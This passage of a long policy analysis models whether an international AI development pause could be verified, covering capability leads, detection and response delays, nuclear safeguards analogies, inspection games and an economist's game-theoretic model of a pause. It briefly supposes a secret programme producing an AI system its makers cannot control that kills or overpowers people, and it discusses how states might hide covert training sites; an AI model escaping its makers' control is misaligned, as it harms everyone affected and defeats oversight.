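| 4 months | 63 months |
| 6 months | 36 months |
| 8 months | 8 months |

Each month of permanent lead shortens the limit by about 14 months. A permanent gap as large as the one on private benchmarks would leave the agreement no safer than if the whole lead were permanent. But the open developers may also trail because they have fewer resources, so the gap between two equally matched states might close completely.

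### Why a secret programme would be harder to copy

The four-month figure comes from an open race, in which followers can read published research, train on the outputs of the leader's models, hire its engineers and see which products succeed. A covert programme would prevent most of this. The other side could still spy, and might have discovered the programme that way. A spy could pass on a short description of a new training method more easily than a terabyte of weights, so a lead in methods might not last as long as a lead in finished models.

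Anthropic's recent behaviour suggests that developers expect secrecy to slow their rivals. In autumn 2026 it let METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also called the details commercially sensitive, so the company had a second reason to hide them.

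Public comparisons also miss models that a company has finished but not released. Anthropic completed three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's measured pace of progress since October 2025 is about 1.7 times the earlier rate, or 1.9 times when the estimate includes recent internal models. Closed developers' true lead is therefore probably longer than the published lag.

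### Whether AI research could make a lead grow

A lead could also grow after the breach is discovered if better AI speeds up its holder's research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that how far one project can get ahead of the others depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far greater ability. If this takes weeks, a project three months ahead could finish before its rivals begin, but if it takes decades, several projects would probably advance together.

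The evidence that AI speeds up AI research became much stronger during 2026. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review limited the gain because Anthropic's staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. In August, a company report estimated that the speedup was less than twofold. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models for that rating.

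METR's assessment followed in November, after eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. It found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, with high uncertainty, and put the overall speedup between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. People still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants.

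These figures allow a rough test of whether a lead would grow. Suppose that each month of lead makes research faster by a fraction k of its ordinary speed. A lead of G months then adds 12kG months a year, while the rival's copying and learning remove λG. The lead grows if

12k > λ.

For a lead to grow, k must be above 5.8% if the lead would otherwise halve every year, or above 2.9% if it would otherwise halve every two years.

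In the year METR studied, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in about 23 months at its earlier pace, a 90% increase in speed. If AI caused 80% of that increase, each month of progress made research about 3% faster. METR's range for the speedup implies values from 1.5% to 4.4%. At 3%, a lead that rivals would otherwise halve every year would take about two years to halve, and the tolerable detection lag would fall from 119 months to about 60. A lead that would otherwise halve every two years might not shrink at all, and the tolerable lag would fall from 63 months to eight or fewer.

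The estimate of k comes from one company over one year. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Rivals can copy an advance like that, as DeepSeek did. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration and expects autonomous AI systems to contribute more soon, so k could rise.

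Developers may not recognise the change in time. Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet it. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the line by July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously identified such an acceleration only after it happened. A rival government, with far less information, would probably notice even later.

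### What a lead could buy

Cheating for commercial gain is probably the easiest kind to deter. A covert programme cannot sell its best system without revealing it, and followers can then offer something similar within months. By August 2026, open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and multi-step tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Other governments can also cut off the programme's access to customers. Most of the commercial gain is therefore a flow gain, and the ordinary cartel condition covers it fairly well.

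The military gains might last longer, but the political scientist James Fearon doubts they would be large between two nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, with no realistic way to rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons inside the attacker's country. Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike somewhat more effective, but he expects the threatened state to respond. He offers no defense against an AI that could manipulate the people who control the weapons.

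His argument allows for smaller gains, such as better intelligence, more effective drones and successful cyberattacks, but most of these take time to realise. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and production lines, and then thousands of decisions about how the armed forces will use it. A state with a better model therefore benefits from it only after a delay, during which its rival may catch up.

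If the violator starts fielding new weapons when its programme is discovered, and this takes two years, a lead that halves every year will have shrunk to a quarter of its size by the time the weapons are ready. In the lead model, this delay raises the tolerable detection lag from 119 months to more than 40 years. If the lead never fades, the delay raises the tolerable lag only from eight months to about nine. The delay applies less to cyberattacks, because software needs no factory, and a programme could also shorten it by preparing to field its weapons before discovery.

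The final payoff would be a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, and that this would make any arms control agreement very unstable. Fearon's argument implies that winning the research race might not be enough, because the loser would still have its nuclear weapons. The earlier model, where domination was worth 21 a year, restraint 3 and collapse 1, can include both views. A state sure that reaching the threshold would bring domination refrained only if its chance of getting there undetected was at most 10%. If it instead sees a one-in-four chance that reaching the threshold would bring domination, and expects 1 a year otherwise, it will refrain if its chance of getting there undetected is at most 40%.

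The government makes this choice based on its own beliefs. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, even if they are wrong.

### A catastrophe that would strike the cheater too

A secret programme might also produce a system that its makers could not control. If that system killed or overpowered people everywhere, the violator would suffer along with its rival, so cheating might not be worthwhile even if it were certain to go undetected.

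*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* develops this argument with a simple model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. The essay assumes that winning is as good as losing is bad, that the two sides have equal chances if both race, and that the winner might lose control of its AI. The table uses invented values of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for catastrophe.

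| What the two states do | First state's payoff, 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first state builds | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

With a 5% chance of catastrophe, a state does best to build whatever its rival does. With a 20% chance, it does best to hold back if its rival does, and to build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The switch between the two situations comes at 10% because these values make catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good, the switch would come at 50%.

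In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other to comply. Monitoring still matters, because a state that wrongly suspects its rival of racing has a reason to race too. The essay acknowledges that the hard part is assuring each side that the other is complying.

The argument also requires both governments to believe that the risk is high enough. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but neither would decide whether a state cheats. President Trump has opposed Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, according to The Indian Express. A government might also think its own secret programme would be safer than an open race because it would have no visible competitor to beat. It could be wrong, since a hidden team has fewer outsiders to check its work and has to finish before anyone finds it.

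The model has only two choices, build or don't build, but a real violator could exceed the limit by a little. Suppose each month of work beyond the limit gains the violator 0.25 a year, and the added risk reduces each state's payoff by 0.01 a year times the square of the number of months. The first month then gains the violator 0.25 and does it 0.01 of harm. The violator would keep going until about twelve and a half months, when further work would add as much harm as gain. If the two governments became more afraid of AI, they could agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by going slightly past it.

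They could remove the temptation by setting the limit at twelve and a half months, but each would have stopped there anyway without an agreement. In this example, any agreement that requires more restraint than fear alone would produce leaves some reason to cheat, unless a known danger point lay just above the limit and made even a small breach frightening.

The threat of ending the agreement can still deter small breaches, because a permanent lead of one month is worth 0.25 a year and the lost cooperation is worth 2. But the violator has to expect the other side to notice such a small breach and end the agreement over it. The sugar refiners usually let an occasional small breach pass.

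## Measuring the delay from breach to effective response

The time limits on secret cheating worked out so far, such as eight months for a permanent lead, run from the start of the breach until the other side's response takes effect. An assessor therefore has to estimate how long the response will take as well as how long it takes to spot a hidden data centre. Nuclear inspectors have planned around such delays since the 1970s, and their methods offer a starting point for AI.

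### Four stages from breach to response

In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, argued that the treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles should be judged by whether the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviets the benefit of that violation. Smaller violations could go unnoticed. A 1989 American assessment of the planned START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, cited by Gan, likewise distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

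In an AI agreement, the detection lag is the time it takes to get a first signal and then convincing evidence. The response delay is the time the government takes to decide plus the time its response needs to work.

Suppose a covert programme has a breakout time of 12 months. Satellite analysts notice an odd building after four months and need three more to establish that it holds AI chips. The injured government argues for two months about what to do, then needs four months to restart its own frontier research. The table compares this case with two improvements.

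| Months taken by each stage | Signal | Convincing evidence | Decision | Effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Instant signal | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Response prepared in advance | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 8.5 |

In this example, preparing the response in advance would save slightly more time than having a satellite that detected the breach immediately. If the breakout time were six months, a government that took six months to respond would be too late even if a spy reported the breach on the first day.

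Governments often have a signal long before they have convincing evidence. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its rival has a covert programme, and then finds a building that is ten times as likely to exist if the rival is cheating as if it is not. The chance rises to 53%, which is hardly enough to justify ending a treaty. A second, independent sign of the same strength, such as unexplained power use, raises it to 92%.

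How much certainty a government demands is a political choice. Daley recalls the early 1963 negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert. If four of 20 suspicious tremors were secret tests, three random inspections would have had a 51% chance of catching at least one, and seven an 85% chance. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

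### Counting back from the bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table compares these estimates with the IAEA's timeliness goals, which are its target times for detecting a diversion in states where it has not ruled out undeclared nuclear work.

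| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals equal or exceed the upper end of the estimated conversion times. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before a visit one month later. The conversion estimates are cautious in one respect, because they assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and made the non-nuclear parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out these assumptions and adds that longer detection times may be acceptable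 in a state that the IAEA has cleared of undeclared work. But the goals leave no time for governments to respond. By Nitze's test, a finding on the last day of the conversion time helps only if governments can respond before the state assembles the weapon.

The rough AI equivalent of conversion time is how long a data centre would need to finish a forbidden training run. At 10^15 operations a second per H100, 1,000 chips would reach the limit of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in 12 days, and 10,000 chips would reach it in 28 hours. Monthly visits to the larger data centre would be far too infrequent to stop such a run. A run a thousand times bigger would occupy the same 10,000 chips for about three years, so inspectors could check for it less often. Inspection schedules would need to depend on both the size of the cluster and the size of the run the other side fears.

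### Breakout time under the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used breakout time to mean the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped complying. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two to three months. The deal's limits on Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium raised it to about a year.

The deal also set deadlines for responding. Iran and the other parties had up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. Talks about a breach could last 35 days, and United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint to the Security Council unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Even if these steps followed one after another, they would take 89 days, leaving the other parties about nine months for sanctions to work or to take stronger action.

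The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. By 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks, while the Security Council procedure for restoring sanctions alone required 30 days. Britain, France and Germany started that procedure in August 2025, two months after air strikes on Iran's enrichment sites, and the sanctions returned a month later. A response time that is short enough when governments sign an agreement can therefore become too long if the breakout time shrinks, as it might in AI when chips and methods improve.

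The one-year figure also left out the time needed to build a weapon, and it was based on what Iran could do with its known plants. A secret plant could have shortened the year, so the deal still depended on inspectors and intelligence agencies to find one.

### How to space inspections

Mathematicians study the timing of inspections with inspection games, in which an inspector chooses when to look and an operator chooses when to cheat. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) divides these games by the inspector's aim. In "playing for time" games, the inspector tries to minimize the delay between violation and discovery. In "critical time" games, the inspector wins only by discovering the violation within a fixed period, an idea that comes from the IAEA's conversion times. A capability lead that grows month by month fits the playing-for-time games, because every month of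 earlier discovery helps, while a lead that brings domination once it reaches a certain size fits the critical-time games.

*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves a simple case in which a violator tries to go undiscovered for as long as possible. The inspector carries out a thorough inspection at the end of each year and can make one more visit during the year. If that visit always falls in the middle of the year, a violator can start just after either inspection and go undiscovered for six months. The inspector does better by choosing the date at random, making each date slightly more likely than the one before, up to about 19 August, and never visiting after that. A violator who starts by then can expect 4.4 months before discovery, and one who starts later can expect less. If the inspector can choose among only three dates, the best random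 plan gives the violator an expected 5.5 months.

Surprise helps much less if the violator can wait for the visit and then start. A violator who starts in January has until the visit, and one who starts just after the visit has the rest of the year. Those two periods always add up to 12 months, so one of them must average at least six, however the inspector randomises the date. A fixed midyear visit is then as good as any other plan. Avenhaus and Krieger find that fixed dates are also best in more general games where the violator plans step by step, including games where both sides do, which Avenhaus and Canty (2005) had studied in *Playing for time*.

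If inspections are evenly spaced and never miss a violation, a violator can hide for at most the interval between visits. If a single visit during the year misses half of all violations, the inspector should make it after four months rather than at midyear. A violator who starts in January then has an even chance of being found at four months and is otherwise found at the end of the year, so the average delay is eight months. One who starts just after the visit also stays hidden for eight months, until the end of the year.

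The best inspection schedule for a declared data centre depends on whether the operator can tell when inspectors are looking. Staff will know when inspectors arrive, so regular visits work almost as well as random ones. Remote sensors can take readings without the staff knowing, so random timing is better for them. The inspectorate can still publish its overall strategy. When inspections sometimes raise false alarms, according to Avenhaus and Krieger, announcing a strategy and sticking to it may persuade an operator to comply when the inspectorate could not otherwise do so. In *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), as in the cartel condition, deterrence requires only that cheating be worth less than complying.

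### What could reveal secret training

Training a large model requires chips, so chip records could provide the earliest signal of a breach. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, power-use data, whistleblower tips and inspections of suspicious sites, and that they track new chips from the factory. A missing batch doesn't prove a breach, since someone may have lost, resold or scrapped the chips. But investigators could notice it months before any secret training begins.

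Construction and power use can also reveal a programme before it trains anything. With servers and cooling, 500,000 H100s would use roughly 700 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces. But newer chips would need less power for the same work, and a state could spread the H100s over 100 sites of seven megawatts each, which would look much like ordinary industry. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their proposals cover small sites as well as large ones. They expect a state working alone to learn the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but not what the rival's computers are doing.

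Learning that requires access to the chips or the people who use them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months:

- Security features inside the chips that record what the chips do.
- Network taps that copy the data passing between chips.
- Sensors such as power meters, which help check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
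- Programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers.
- Interviews with staff.
- Spying by national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think a state could already largely set up the layers that rely on people, but say it is unclear how well these would work. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. A cheating state could probably evade the layers that rely on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Even a perfect sensor covers only the equipment it monitors, so only missing-chip records or people could reveal chips that never entered the system.

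Estimates of when the whole system could work differ widely. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort. States would need to install special hardware in their data centres and build a facility that both sides trust to check the results without exposing secrets. Scher and colleagues think their ban would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025.

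Much of the difference comes from how much access each proposal requires. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring. Harack and colleagues want a system that could cover even secret military and intelligence work without revealing it. Governments willing to reveal more could therefore start sooner, but with some loss of security. Until one of these systems is in place, assessors should assume that detecting a breach will take a long time.

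### The chance of finding a programme in time

The earlier model of random detection, in which watchers catch covert programmes at a constant rate, also gives the chance of a finding before the response window closes. With m findings a month and a window of w months, that chance is

1 − e^(−mw).

Gan uses this formula too. The table gives the result for several rates and windows.

| Findings a month (average wait) | 3-month window | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
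|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (50 months) | 6% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| 0.05 (20 months) | 14% | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 0.1 (10 months) | 26% | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| 0.2 (5 months) | 45% | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5 (2 months) | 78% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

The chance of a timely finding depends only on the product of m and w, so doubling the window helps as much as doubling the rate. With a breakout time of 12 months, cutting the response delay from nine months to six doubles the window from three months to six. At 0.1 findings a month, this raises the chance of a timely finding from 26% to 45%, without better satellites or spies. A 90% chance within a six-month window would require an average wait of about 2.6 months for a finding. A much lower chance may still deter a cautious government.

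The detection rates of independent methods add up. If each of the six layers found covert programmes at a rate of 0.05 a month, together they would have an 83% chance of finding one within six months. But a single method of concealment could defeat several layers at once. If the programme used only unregistered chips without monitoring devices, the three layers that depend on people would have a 59% chance of finding it in that time. If its few staff were also too loyal to talk, only intelligence agencies could still find it, with a 26% chance.

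The detection rate could also change over time, rising as a programme builds more sites and recruits more people, and perhaps falling over longer periods. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, observe that tools for detecting secret nuclear work have tended to improve in bursts after crises, while commercial progress steadily improves the technology that helps states hide it. If AI follows the same pattern, an agreement's detection rate could drop between crises as developers learn to train the same model with fewer chips.

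### Findings that come after the model exists

The formula counts every finding within the window as equally useful, but a finding's usefulness also depends on how far the work has progressed. If inspectors find a hidden cluster halfway through a training run, cutting its power can stop the run. If they find it a day after the run ends, the violator may already have copied the weights, and the finding comes too late to serve as a warning.

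Late information still has some value when a lead builds up gradually. In the lead model, if each month of secrecy adds one month of lead, a finding in the ninth month rather than the twelfth prevents three months of additional lead. But if the copied model already gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the finding comes too late.

The parties to an agreement aimed at warning must therefore detect a forbidden run while it is still going on. Suppose the run takes 60 days, investigators need 20 days to confirm a suspicion, and the parties need 10 days to cut the power. The checks must then be no more than 30 days apart, even if each check is perfect. Daley recommends equipment that certifies what the chips are doing during training, a quick procedure for investigating suspicions, and consequences that the parties agree on beforehand. These measures would shorten several of the delays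 at once, but they would do little about a hidden cluster without such equipment, because investigators would first have to find the cluster.

### When a state expels the inspectors

A state could also cheat openly by ending inspections and using its declared data centres for forbidden work. Studies of nuclear weapons call this "sprinting", as opposed to "hiding". Allison and Herzog add that a state may switch from hiding to sprinting if it fears exposure.

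The detection lag in an open breakout is close to zero. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so the other side would not need to prove what was happening inside the buildings. That leaves the response delay, during which the violator has far more computing power than a covert programme would.

Suppose a state takes back 40 million of its own H100-equivalents from monitored data centres, while unrestricted open research would use 100 million. If the pace of research scales with the square root of compute, the state moves at 63% of the unrestricted pace. A rival that started level and restarts its own work within four months is by then only about two and a half months behind, much less than the eight-month lead at which cheating became worthwhile in the earlier example.

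An open breakout is more dangerous if the agreement came late. If the state is only three months of unrestricted work away from a decisive strategic advantage, 40 million chips could do that work in less than five months, compared with three and a half years for 500,000 hidden chips. If the state first did 14 months of hidden research, the open phase would take just over three months. A rival that needs four months to respond would then be too late, even if it knew about the breakout from the first day.

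## Comparing the two times in a solved model of a pause

A model of an AI pause by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines the cheater's breakout time, the other side's time to notice and respond, and the cost of monitoring. In the main example, a pause between two rival countries can hold for about 19 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost them more than they gain from pausing. The 19-month figure depends on invented numbers, but the reason the pause ends is more general. If both countries keep building data centres during the pause, a country that cheats later can break out faster.

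### How a follower catches a rival that has stopped

In Gan's model, one country leads in AI and the other is six months behind. They agree to stop improving their systems once AI can do machine learning engineering. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement while the leader keeps it, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fairly steady amount each month. It also picks up methods the leader has already discovered, which economists call diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion slows as the follower catches up because there is less left to copy.

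Let a be the progress that the follower's own research adds each month, δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes, and G the gap. The follower's speed is then a + δG, and it draws level after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace by making one month of progress per month, 0.8 of it from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Then u is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, so the follower catches up in ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. It closes just over four months of the gap in the first six months and takes about another six to close the rest. If all its progress had come from its own research, it would have caught up in six months.

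The inputs are from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan inferred from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month one. Nobody has measured this share directly. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows, gives 81%.

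### The same gap, but less time

While both countries comply, the gap stays at six months. Gan assumes they keep building data centres and that their compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day.

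The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. It falls by less than half each year because more chips don't speed up diffusion.

A detection standard that is adequate on the first day of a pause can therefore be too slow later, even if inspectors meet it. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any breach within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors catch it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader about six weeks before it was caught.

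### What each country stands to gain

Closer monitoring could make up for the lost time, but it costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the pause is worth. To find that limit, Gan gives both countries the same invented values. Survival is worth 1, and sole control of the outcome is worth 4 more. If both hold back or both race, each expects half of the control, which brings the total value to 3. Each country's payoff is its total value multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus the cost of development or delay.

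| What happens | Value if no catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival never responds | 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 3 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival breaks out | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances, so both sides advance and get 1.0 each.

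To set up the agreement, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower accepts, both pay for it in advance. Each then chooses to hold back or secretly advance. If one cheats and the monitors find out in time, the other can restart its own programme, which turns the breakout into a race. If the monitors don't find out in time, the cheater gets a payoff of 3.2 and the other country gets 0.6.

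The threat to restart is credible because restarting has a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for waiting. A restart raises the risk of catastrophe and costs more than waiting, but the share of control it wins back is worth more than the added risk and cost combined.

### The least monitoring that deters and the most they will pay for

Let m be the number of findings a month that monitors would make against a cheater, and w the response window in months. As in the earlier detection arithmetic, a programme escapes notice for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). A cheater gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it is caught, so compliance is at least as good when

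3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides and dividing by 2.2 gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ 0.383, so the least monitoring that deters a breach is

m = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, this is about 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months. If the window is half as long, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the rate of findings per month. The pause is worth 2.5 before this cost and a race is worth 1.0, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. This limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month, an average wait of 18 months. Deterring cheating requires at least 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the window in months, so the two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the countries could still deter cheating,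 but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

The table compares the two times as the pause goes on, assuming that a country can restart its programme as soon as monitors report a breach.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
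| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the latest date at which the countries would accept the agreement and keep it. This date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the response delay.

| Cost of monitoring | No response delay | One month | Two months |
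|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| As assumed | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

At the assumed cost, each month a government takes to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. At double the cost, the countries would need a window of nearly 14 months, but they have only 12 on the first day. At half the cost, the pause could last almost its full planned 36 months. After month 31.8, a follower would no longer have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

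### When the rivals are closely matched

A follower with more compute relies less on diffusion and doesn't slow down as much near the end. In the next table, the follower is always six months behind, but its own research supplies a growing share of its progress.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start, months | Latest date for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
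| 61% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 | Never |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

In the last case, the countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. They could still reach an agreement if monitoring cost half as much, because they would then need a window of only 3.45 months.

If the countries are also level in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. If a six-month lead is decisive, the countries can never agree. If it takes a nine-month lead, they can keep an agreement until month 5.7, and if it takes a 12-month lead, until month 12.4.

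The cartel models found the opposite, that similar strength helps sustain an agreement, because each firm could retaliate at full scale. In Gan's model, a restart always restores an evenly divided race, however little compute the injured side has, so a stronger follower is better at cheating but no better at retaliating. Two real states of similar strength would probably see both effects.

The latest date also depends on how much control each side expects. If the leader expected 55% of control, both in a race and under the agreement, the date would drop from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60% it would drop to month 2.9. The follower would be harder to deter because it would gain less from restraint and just as much from a successful breakout. If the leader expected only 45%, the agreement could last until month 25.7.

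### A deterred breach could still succeed

The deterrence condition allows an attempted breakout to succeed 68% of the time. A cheater gains 0.7 over honesty if it escapes notice and loses 1.5 if the monitors catch it, so a 32% chance of being caught is enough to cancel the expected gain. The agreement therefore protects each country by making a breakout unattractive to its rival, but does much less to stop one that the rival attempts anyway.

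A government might want more protection than that. The table shows how much monitoring the countries would need on the first day of the pause to hold the chance of a successful breakout to a given level.

| Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Findings a month needed | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (enough to deter) | 0.032 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.2 |

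Each country gains only 1.5 from the pause, so neither would pay for enough monitoring to hold a breakout's chance of success even to 50%. If the two countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 51% of the time. Holding that to 10% would be worthwhile only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

A government can misjudge its rival, whose leaders might value victory more than expected or overestimate their ability to hide a breach. A country that complies while its rival cheats can expect a payoff of about 0.73, allowing for the chance that monitors catch the breach in time. At the start of the pause, it still does better by joining than by racing if it thinks the chance that it has misjudged its rival is below 36%. By month 18, when monitoring has become more expensive, that chance must be below 3%. On these numbers, two governments that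 merely suspected each other of irrationality would abandon the pause well before month 18.9.

### How much depends on the invented values

The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all of its output. The payoffs, the 6.89-month limit and the 12-month catch-up time follow from the printed equations, but the inputs are much less certain than the algebra.

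Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the countries would need a window of 8.9 months, and the agreement could last only until about month 11. If control were worth 2, an unanswered breakout would be worth 1.6, the same as mutual restraint, and neither side would have a reason to cheat.

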